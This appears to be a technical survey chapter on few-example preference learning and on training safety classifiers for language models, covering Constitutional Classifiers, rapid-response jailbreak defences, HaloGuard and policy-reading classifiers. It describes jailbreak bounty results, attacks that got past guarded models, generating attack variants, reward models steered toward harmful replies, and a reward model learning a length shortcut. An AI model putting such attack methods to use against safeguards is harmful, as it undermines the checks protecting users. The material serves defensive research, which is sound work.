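| Method | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 8 examples in the prompt | 80.0% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| LoRA on 130 examples | 77.5% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| Steering with 12 examples | 74.3% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| Steering with 130 examples | 78.0% | 78.9% | 77.2% |
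| GPT-4o, for reference | 85.7% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

Steering beat the other ways of using examples overall, and most of the gain came from the first 12 examples. The table doesn't support the paper's suggestion that few-example methods work best on narrow, well-specified tasks such as safety. The largest gain was in reasoning, and on safety, eight examples in the prompt did better than steering with 130. The paper's explanation, that a few mathematics problems can't represent all of mathematics, is plausible, and results on safety tests that included images fit it better, rising from 79.6% to 98.2%.

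The paper's other test used wrong answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to exploit a known bias. When the wrong answer was padded to be longer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right one only 1.4% of the time, and GPT-4o 3.9%. Steering with 80 examples raised Qwen's score to 78.4%, but the model may have learned to prefer shorter answers rather than true ones. If the wrong answer is nearly always longer, choosing the shorter answer fits the examples as well as choosing the true one, and would also score well on the test. A model trained against such a reward might learn to write very short replies.

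Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can't use it with a model available only through an online service.

### Training a reward model to learn from examples

Prior knowledge can also come from earlier preference data. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna, 2022) applies this idea to robotics, where each new task would otherwise need more comparisons than people can reasonably give. The method trains a preference model on data from earlier tasks, then adapts it to a new one with a handful of comparisons. This should work best when the new task resembles the earlier ones, because the earlier data then help separate relevant features from accidental ones.

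Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to adapt to different preferences without further changes to its weights. They used one large preference dataset instead of many tasks. Each training input contained 1 to 16 judged pairs as demonstrations, followed by a new pair to judge. The developer can later replace the demonstrations with examples of a different preference.

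The model gives each reply two scores, a utility u and a confidence s, both of which depend on the demonstrations. For replies a and b, it computes

μ = sigmoid(u(a) − u(b))

τ = log(1 + e^s(a)) + log(1 + e^s(b)) + 1

Here μ is the predicted probability that a is better, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and τ measures confidence in that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of the probability is. A larger τ makes the curve narrower. The training loss rewards correct predictions but adds a penalty for moving away from a flat curve, on which every probability is equally plausible. The penalty shrinks as the number of demonstrations, N, grows.

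With the penalty strength the researchers preferred, 0.1 / N, the loss is lowest when

μ = (1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N)

This gives a probability of 0.917 for one demonstration and 0.988 for eight, so the ideal score gaps are 2.4 and 4.4. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with hard labels, the gap would keep growing. The penalty limits the model's confidence but doesn't help it identify which of several matching features the developer meant.

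The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores responses on substance rather than style. The ± figures are standard deviations over four runs with randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Chat | Safety | Average of four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 ± 12.6 | 85.6 ± 15.4 | 60.5 ± 3.5 |
| 8 | 66.6 ± 1.9 | 91.7 ± 0.2 | 67.6 ± 1.6 |
| 64 | 70.1 ± 3.0 | 95.4 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.0 |
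| None (fixed Bradley-Terry model) | 69.3 | 96.0 | 70.2 |

On standard preferences, the adaptable model matches a fixed one when given 64 demonstrations and does worse when given eight. Adaptability is useful when the preferences change. When the researchers reversed the labels so that the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest replies, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. It could also follow a mixture of the two preferences. When only some of the 64 demonstrations had reversed labels, the model followed the reversed preference on a similar share of new moral dilemmas, with an average difference of 7.6 percentage points between the two shares.

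Hong and colleagues also used the model as a reward for training a small language model in mathematics. They gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as demonstrations. The trained model solved 53.8% of a set of 500 problems, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% for a program that checked answers exactly. Such scores vary by about two points by chance, and a version with a stronger penalty reached only 50.2%, so this is weak evidence that a reward model given eight examples can beat an answer checker.

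### Multiplying a small set of labels

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) starts with 3,000 labelled pairs, a small dataset for reward modelling but far more than a handful. It generates more training data from these pairs but, unlike methods that build safety classifiers from a few examples, does not write new prompts or replies.

The method first fine-tunes a language model to reason about questions. The model then judges each labelled pair several times without seeing the label, explaining its reasoning each time. A program marks each judgement right or wrong and pairs every right one with every wrong one. For example, two right judgements and three wrong ones make six training pairs. Training on these pairs makes the right reasoning more likely and the wrong reasoning less likely.

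Some pairs count more than others. The program calls a judgement strong or weak according to how predictable its wording was to the model, and assigns it a grade g of 2 (right and strong), 1 (right and weak), −1 (wrong and weak) or −2 (wrong and strong). The weight of a training pair is

w = log(1 + exp(α × |g(right) − g(wrong)|))

When α is 1, two strong judgements get a weight of 4.02 and two weak ones get 2.13. All the information about what people prefer comes from the original 3,000 labels, so the extra pairs add none. A pair contributes nothing if the model always or never judges it correctly.

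| Model | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no further training | 65.0% | 62.9% | 66.4% | 51.0% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 61.2% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 68.0% |
| GFRIEND | 80.4% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

GFRIEND's lead over the Bradley-Terry model is probably misleading. Random guessing would score 50%, so a reward model at 44.2% has learned something harmful or had a poor training run. The gain over the untrained model, 6 to 15 points on the three general tests, is a fairer measure. Accuracy also fell surprisingly far without the weights, from 83.9% to 66.2%, which is below the Bradley-Terry model's 68.5%, even though the weights only change how much each pair counts.

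### Turning judged pairs into written rules

A developer can also derive written rules from judged pairs. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles that might explain the label on each pair. Their program grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. The model then applied every remaining principle to all the pairs, voting for a reply or marking the principle as irrelevant, much like a labelling function. The program discarded principles that were wrong more often than right or that rarely applied, and kept the best few. A language model can then label new pairs using the resulting list.

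The main test used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to check them. On the original human labels, the principles made almost no difference, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the annotators' choices. The researchers then reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. Inverting its usual judgement would have scored about 73%, so the principles captured most of the reversal. Using five times as much data (324 pairs) made little difference. The figures were 34% and 61%, again a little below what inversion would achieve.

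Rules that fit the data by chance are a problem here too. If a developer tested 400 irrelevant rules on 65 pairs, about 27 would be right at least 60% of the time. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that the annotators may not have used any of them. Some lists included a preference for verbose or redundant replies, but a developer can read such a rule and delete it.

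Xie and colleagues check each explanation more thoroughly. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a language model proposes criteria for one pair and then tests whether a judge using them picks the preferred reply. If not, the model revises them, up to ten times. A second step removes duplicates. It represents each criterion as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and chooses criteria to maximise

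C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² n) )

Here E holds the vectors of the n chosen criteria, det is the determinant, and ε is set to 0.5. A single criterion with a vector of length 1 gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The formula measures how varied the criteria are but not how accurate they are, so the earlier check has to keep out bad criteria.

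The process stopped after 70 pairs, when new criteria added almost nothing, and left about 60 criteria under five headings. These criteria predicted new judgements reasonably well. With them, Qwen3-8B's average over the four benchmarks rose from 81.8% to 84.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 86.3% to 88.9%. Inverse Constitutional AI did almost as well with Qwen3-8B, at 84.5%.

On RewardBench2, one of the four, Qwen3-8B with the criteria scored 80.9%, compared with 78.2% for a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data, which is misleading because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% without any criteria, and the comparison leaves out the data used to train Qwen3-8B itself. Another Skywork reward model scored 86.5%. The choice of criteria also explains only part of the gain. With the larger Qwen3-32B, criteria picked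 at random from the pool gained 3.6 points, more than half of the full method's 6.7.

Still, the criteria produced useful training labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs labelled with them won 54.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 55.1% for a model trained on Skywork's labels. After correction for style, the model trained with the criteria scored higher, at 57.0% compared with 50.3%. Two papers extend the approach to images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives a fixed positive reward to the image that a judge prefers under the inferred criteria and a fixed negative reward to the other. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) fits a weight to each criterion, with a penalty that removes the less useful criteria.

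### Choosing examples the model can use

The choice of examples matters most when there are very few. The standard deviation of Hong and colleagues' safety score fell from 15.4 points with one demonstration to 0.2 with eight, although on code it was still 6.1 with eight. In a separate test on the stubborn negotiating style, Kwon and colleagues varied the example negotiations, the word for the style and the explanations. GPT-3 beat the supervised model every time, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter most.

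The model also has to understand the concept. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 to find outcomes of simple games that met a named standard, such as equality or the greatest total welfare. They gave it no examples. Naming and defining the standard raised accuracy by 48 points on average. The gain fell to 36 points when the researchers shuffled the payoffs of these well-known games, probably because GPT-3 had partly relied on having seen the usual versions. In the reversed-label test, GPT-4o followed the written principles, but GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same ones. Understanding a rule was apparently not enough for a model to apply it against its own tendencies.

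Scores on general benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method learns an unfamiliar preference. Rules that Auto-Rubric inferred from human labels and from GPT-4's labels performed almost identically (84.6% and 84.4%), which suggests that both sets mostly describe ordinary good answers. Xie and colleagues warn that such rules may miss the finer points of specialised areas such as adversarial safety. A self-harm policy falls between ordinary and unfamiliar preferences. A capable model already penalises contempt, but it may not check for a crisis line the user can reach, which this developer wants.

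To teach that rule, the developer could copy reply D from the self-harm page and change only the French helpline to an American one. Both replies would be equally long and warm, so neither length nor warmth could explain why the original is better. One such pair rules out far more features than an ordinary pair, which eliminates half on average. A sentence explaining that the user must be able to call the number would narrow the possibilities further. Neither the pair nor the explanation would help with the nurse who asks when a painkiller becomes dangerous, so that case would need its own example.

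## Safety classifiers trained on synthetic data written from rules

A developer who wants a safety classifier for a new kind of harm may have no texts to label, because few users have asked the dangerous questions and nobody wants to collect the answers. A language model can write these texts instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers for Anthropic this way, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the model's reply. The language model generated the training texts from written rules, whereas Constitutional AI used written principles to choose between replies.

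### From a list of categories to a classifier

The rules in the main experiment concerned chemical weapons. A short list of harmful categories covered acquiring, producing and dispersing them. A much longer harmless list had three groups: ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking; harms that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing, which this classifier was meant to ignore; and everyday requests such as gardening advice. The process then ran as follows:

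1. A model trained to be helpful, with no training in refusing, writes requests for every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to those requests.
3. Another model removes texts in which the writer refused by accident.
4. Language models and programs produce further versions by translating, paraphrasing and adding known ways of getting round safeguards.
5. Anthropic adds a stock of ordinary harmless text from contractors and fine-tunes a language model on everything.

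Each generated text gets its label from the instruction given to the model that wrote it, so no one labels it by hand. A request written for "purifying restricted chemicals" counts as harmful, and one written for "the chemistry of cooking" counts as harmless. The label is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction. If the model refuses to write a harmful request, its refusal enters the data labeled as harmful. The model may also write something off topic, or write a harmful request when asked for a harmless one.

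Filters can remove refusals and off-topic text fairly easily, but finding mislabelled examples requires judging where the boundary between harmless and forbidden lies. Sharma and colleagues had this problem when they used a language model to generate attacks, along with harmless requests for comparison. The harmless requests were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisier, and the team left this data out of its improved classifiers.

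The classifiers also worked best when the team started from a model with no safety training. A model that has learned to treat every mention of explosives as harmful has to unlearn this before it can apply a narrower rule about chemical weapons.

Users see a reply while the model is still writing it, so the reply classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once this estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

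L = λ × L_next + sum over positions t of BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, p_t is the estimate at token t, and BCE is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ is its weight.

Early in training, p_t is the estimate at that token alone. It gradually becomes the highest estimate so far in the reply, because the system can't restart a reply it has stopped. Suppose a harmless reply gets estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Under the later rule these count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the loss at the third token is 1.20 instead of 0.22. The false alarm raises the loss for the rest of the reply, which the user would not see if the system stopped there.

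### Detection, false refusals and cost

Anthropic first offered people up to $15,000 to defeat a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a usable product.

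The improved version had a longer harmless list, more training data and smaller classifiers, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are its results on chemical weapons:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack attempts blocked | 95% (14% without classifiers) |
| Extra refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra refusals of users' harmless chemistry questions | 3.4 percentage points |
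| False alarms on standard exam questions in chemistry | 1.5% |
| False alarms on very hard chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% |

The classifiers also blocked more attacks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with instructions and 32 examples, and they cost less to run. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own collection while keeping false alarms below set limits.

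The average refusal rate is low, but a few users get far more refusals than others. Most people never ask about chemistry, but a working chemist might have one in four harmless questions blocked. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes more to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry than to the method.

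### Constitutional Classifiers++

The original classifiers judged the request and the reply separately, so they could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the reply along with the request.

This took 50% more compute, so the team put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal.

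In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. The guarded model already computes activations while it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

p_t = sigmoid(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t contains the activations from every layer at token t, and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. On a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

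Training a probe to classify unfinished replies is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the estimate for their shared, harmless opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores (before the sigmoid) over 16 tokens, then weight the loss at each position by the exponential of that average. If the averages at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99% of the weight. The probe is therefore penalised very little for scoring the opening as harmless, but still heavily for a confident false alarm.

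| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply judged separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The classifiers have a serious weakness. One attack got a guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

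The new design clearly uses much less compute, but most of the drop in refusals must have come from something else. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, although their own version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The gain in robustness is likely but uncertain. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal 3.7 weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses, compared with about 19 expected at that rate, which is better evidence that judging both halves together helps. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and much effort.

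The probe also improves the second stage, where the system averages its score with a fine-tuned classifier's. Their errors are more independent than those of two fine-tuned classifiers, so averaging the scores helps for the same reason that combining labelling functions does. But the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Harmless requests near the boundary

Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the harmless list by training classifiers with and without the data generated from it. Both versions also trained on the contractors' ordinary harmless text. Including the data from the list improved attack detection by more than 40%.

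Harmless training examples help a classifier detect harm because they let the developer lower the threshold for flagging a text. Suppose a classifier gives questions about cooking chemistry a score of 0.8. To keep false alarms down, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.8, and the classifier then misses every harmful text that scores 0.7. If it learns to score cooking questions at 0.1, the developer can lower the threshold and catch those texts. In early experiments, the team also reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had wrongly refused and then retraining the classifier.

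The most useful harmless examples share their vocabulary with harmful ones. Three requests could illustrate the self-harm page:

| Request | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user who says he wants to die asks how many painkillers make a fatal overdose | Disallowed | Asks for a method |
| A mother asks whom to call because her son may have taken an overdose of painkillers | Allowed | Seeks urgent help |
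| A student asks why selling painkillers in smaller packs led to fewer fatal overdoses | Allowed | Asks for information, with no method |

If the developer trains a classifier on requests like the first and requests for recipes and holiday plans, it can label every training example correctly by looking for "painkillers" and "overdose", but it would then block the mother's request. If these words appear in 90% of disallowed requests and 1% of allowed ones, they multiply the odds that a request is disallowed by 90. If they appear in 90% of both, they leave the odds unchanged, and the classifier has to use the rest of the request.

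*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, builds its whole training set around this idea. Its rules cover 2,940 subcategories in 46 files. For each harmful subcategory, they list the words it shares with legitimate requests and the requests most easily confused with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. A language model writes each harmful request together with a harmless counterpart, in the same style and with much the same vocabulary, so that only the intent differs.

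The resulting 1.26 million requests are 35% harmful, 48% harmless but near a boundary, and 17% ordinary. The near-boundary requests train the classifier not to block people like the fire investigator, and the ordinary ones train it not to block someone asking for a sandwich recipe. Each of the 46 languages appears in both harmful and harmless requests. If Swahili had appeared only in harmful ones, the classifier could have learned to treat Swahili itself as a sign of harm.

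The smaller HaloGuard model has 0.8 billion parameters and reads only requests. Across seven public tests it averaged an F1 score of 90.9, higher than open classifiers with up to 27 billion parameters. It flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These averages reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how much the twins contributed. HaloGuard's synthetic data also took some of its style from the training portions of public benchmarks, which probably helped on tests of the same kind.

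### When the specification is a few observed failures

Sometimes a developer starts from a successful attack instead of rules, and wants to block similar attempts before other users copy it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example from each of six known types of attack. For each type, a language model summarised how the example worked, then wrote up to 1,000 variants with different harmful aims. The team fine-tuned a safety classifier on these variants and on harmless requests from WildChat, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

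On average across three guarded models, this cut the success rate of the same types of attack by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the team repeated the original examples instead, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it used all the variants.

The researchers also had a language model write text-matching patterns to catch the attacks. These patterns worked well on the original attack types but much less well on altered versions. Hand-written labelling functions usually have the same weakness.

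Peng and colleagues assume that someone notices a successful attack and that one success does limited harm. The second assumption fails for the self-harm page, where a single reply describing a method could lead to a death, so rapid retraining can only supplement a classifier that already works.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, commercial use of the same idea. The security company Sangfor uses it to update a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. After confirming a new threat, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new category of harm, such as gambling, all the harmless texts are also about that topic. The ones for gambling include requests for advice on how to stop.

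The deployed classifier then labels the new texts. On an unfamiliar threat, it tends to either block almost everything or let almost everything through, so the system shifts the training set towards the cases the classifier gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Ming and colleagues report that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over.

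The updated classifier also outperformed fixed classifiers of up to 9 billion parameters on six new threats. That comparison is weak evidence because the fixed classifiers had not been trained on those threats, but the system beat another adaptive method too.

### How many examples a probe needs

Generating more examples costs little, but the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped improving after about a quarter of the available data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied the effect of dataset size more systematically, training probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples.

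Wu and Wei first had to build harder datasets. On many public safety datasets, probes scored almost perfectly with only 32 examples, because the words alone were enough to predict the label. Their six datasets consist of pairs of texts that are identical except for the part that decides the label. In one pair, a request about printing convincing banknotes becomes harmless when the user asks for stage money.

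They measured error as E = 1 − AUC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. For a model with N billion parameters and D labelled examples, error on one family of models roughly followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The first formula gives the floor, the lowest error a probe on that model can reach however many examples it gets. Doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. The second describes how error falls from chance to the floor as examples accumulate, and gives these values:

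| Labelled examples | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A hundred examples barely help here, the next ten thousand help a lot, and going beyond 100,000 adds very little. Further improvement then requires a larger model or a better probe. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token needs fewer examples to get close to its lowest error, but the all-layer probe does better when there are many examples.

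These values come from a test of telling true statements from false ones, and the formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by about 0.03 on average. The same form fitted four other model families, but with different constants. The formula for the floor held on the other five tasks, though it was least accurate on judging whether content violates a written rule, the task closest to applying a written policy. A developer could reasonably expect the same pattern of diminishing returns, but not these exact numbers.

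### Generated text and real traffic

Generating more examples also doesn't make them more like what users write. Generated requests tend to be too tidy, too explicit and longer than the developer asked for. If a language model writes the harmful training texts and people write most of the harmless ones, a classifier may partly learn to recognise machine-written prose. HaloGuard's developers reduce this risk by giving the language model real prompts to imitate, both harmful and harmless. They also ask for shorter texts than they need.

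Test sets also contain far more harmful requests than real traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and HaloGuard's smaller model makes errors at its benchmark rates. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 4,300 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be false alarms. The real share is probably lower, because the tests include harmless requests chosen to be confusing. Anthropic's measurements on its own traffic are therefore more informative, although they are little help in estimating how many harmful requests got through.

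A more serious problem arises when the same rules are used to generate both the training data and the test. The self-harm page doesn't cover a woman who mentions giving away her belongings and later asks how to write a will. A model writing from that page will probably never produce a conversation like hers, so both the training data and the test will lack such conversations, and the classifier could get a perfect score and still fail to flag one. HaloGuard's developers measure coverage by subcategory, which can't reveal a harm that has no subcategory.

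Outside tests help, but when a classifier disagrees with a test, someone still has to decide which is wrong. When HaloGuard appeared to miss harmful requests in public tests, its developers reviewed the cases and concluded that most were labelling mistakes in the tests. They may well be right, since public benchmarks contain many errors. But if reviewers judge such cases by the classifier's own rules, a harm that the rules omit will also look like a labelling mistake.

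Real traffic can expose some of these gaps. Ming and colleagues measure how far each conversation is from its ten most similar training texts, using vectors that represent meaning. They cluster the conversations that are unusually far away, and staff review any cluster of at least 30. This can find a new topic that many users raise, such as gambling. It would probably miss the woman writing her will, because her questions look much like those of anyone putting their affairs in order.

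## Safety classifiers that read the written policy at decision time

A classifier trained on synthetic data stores its rules in its weights. If the developer of the self-harm page exempts medical staff from rule 3, the change has no effect until someone generates new examples and retrains the classifier. The alternative is to give the classifier the written policy with each text. It then returns a verdict, and often a list of the rules the text breaks. For reply E, which gives a French user an American hotline, the correct output would be "not allowed, rule 2".

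In training, the only formal difference is one extra input. An ordinary classifier minimises −log P(y | x), where x is the text and y is the correct label. A policy-reading classifier minimises

−log P(y | r, x)

where r is the set of rules. The hard part is getting the model to use r. If all the training examples came with the same rules, the model could ignore them and still learn every label.

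### Training on many written policies

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) used a wide variety of rules, many of which had nothing to do with harm, such as "Do not give discounts". The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and removed ambiguous ones. They combined the rules into 40,000 written policies, typically with three or four rules each, and had language models write conversations that followed or broke them. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time. Human annotators checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

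The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. The table shows F1 scores for one small model, Qwen3-4B, after training on different data. WildGuard is a standard test of harmful-content detection.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Standard safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench training data | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each, with more examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

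Standard safety data taught the model to recognise familiar harms but barely helped it follow unfamiliar rules. The largest DynaGuard model (8 billion parameters) scored 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3, a classifier built around a fixed list of harms. When a small chat model received DynaGuard's explanations and tried again, its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

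A more direct way to make a model read the rules is to label the same text differently under different written policies. A classifier that ignores the rules has to give both copies the same probability p of being a violation, so its average loss on the two is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is never lower than 0.69, the loss from a coin flip. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call the technique contradictory example training and use it to build a 9-billion-parameter classifier for online platforms. In *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, a language model produces the contradictions by adding an exemption to a rule, widening or narrowing the rule, or changing the evidence it requires. The text then gets a new label under the edited rule. On the self-harm page, for example, an exemption for medical staff would change the label of an accurate answer to the nurse from disallowed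 to allowed.

### AdaGuard and the list of broken rules

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) applied this idea to AI agents, which use tools to do things like send files and edit records. Each of its 10,939 training examples has a written policy of 1 to 100 rules. In some examples, the team changed only what the rules permit, and in others only the record of what the agent did, for instance by removing the user's authorisation. They also shuffled and renumbered the rules so that the classifier couldn't rely on a rule's position.

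AdaGuard writes a short analysis and then lists every broken rule. After supervised training, the team used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a perfect list. For a list with the wrong rules, the reward before a small length penalty is

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq

F_set is twice the number of rules that the predicted and correct lists share, divided by their combined length. F_seq is similar but counts only shared rules in the correct order. Suppose an agent broke rules 2 and 4. A classifier that lists only rule 2 scores 0.67 on both measures and gets a reward of 0.33. A classifier that reports no violation gets −0.5. If the reward depended only on the yes-or-no verdict, the incomplete list would get full reward.

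The table shows the accuracy of the verdicts on AdaGuard's own test and on DynaBench. About half the cases in each are violations.

| Classifier | AdaGuard's test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (fixed list of harms) | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the test that came with their own training data, so neither has learned to apply written policies in general. On its own test, AdaGuard listed exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. It missed 18% of violations and flagged 3% of compliant records, while GPT-5.2 missed 6% and flagged 42%. Feng and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so it is unclear how much the contradictory examples contributed. Reinforcement learning seems to have added little. Accuracy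 on AdaGuard's test rose by about one point for the largest model and fell slightly for the next largest.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both reason in words before giving a verdict. Their design follows Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This approach still needs human labels, but it uses them to teach the model to apply written policies in general.

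OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results below. In the first test, each model received several written policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if the model's verdict was right under every policy. The other two columns are F1 scores on older public datasets.

| Model | All verdicts correct | OpenAI moderation set (2022) | ToxicChat |
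|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (before this training) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The extra training improved the larger model by 14 points on the test with several written policies but by only about 3 on the older datasets. The smaller model did nearly as well as the larger one, which matters for a classifier that has to check a lot of content.

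OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks. This seems to conflict with its launch post, which recommends policy-reading models for highly nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers struggle with. The two recommendations are compatible if the choice depends on how many good labels the developer has. Tens of thousands of expert decisions probably cover many borderline cases that the written policy leaves out, and a model that reads only the policy has to guess how to decide them.

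The reasoning can help a developer find an unclear rule, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model applied the rules. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the written policy.

### The supplied rules and the model's own idea of harm

A policy-reading classifier can score well without using the rules, because most written policies forbid roughly the same things. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, which tests whether a classifier uses the policy it is given. The benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, and nearly every image is allowed under some policies and blocked under others. For example, a rule for medical education permits nudity in a medical setting, while a rule for a family service forbids all nudity.

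Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied the rules to these facts to produce the correct labels. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with the labels in 88 to 90% of cases.

The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts under different written policies. The score is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both verdicts right, calculated for each combination of image and risk type and then averaged across combinations. Suppose two policies allow a medical photograph and two block it, which makes four pairs. A classifier that always blocks the photograph gets half the verdicts right and has an F1 of 67, but its Policy Shift Score is 0.

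| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
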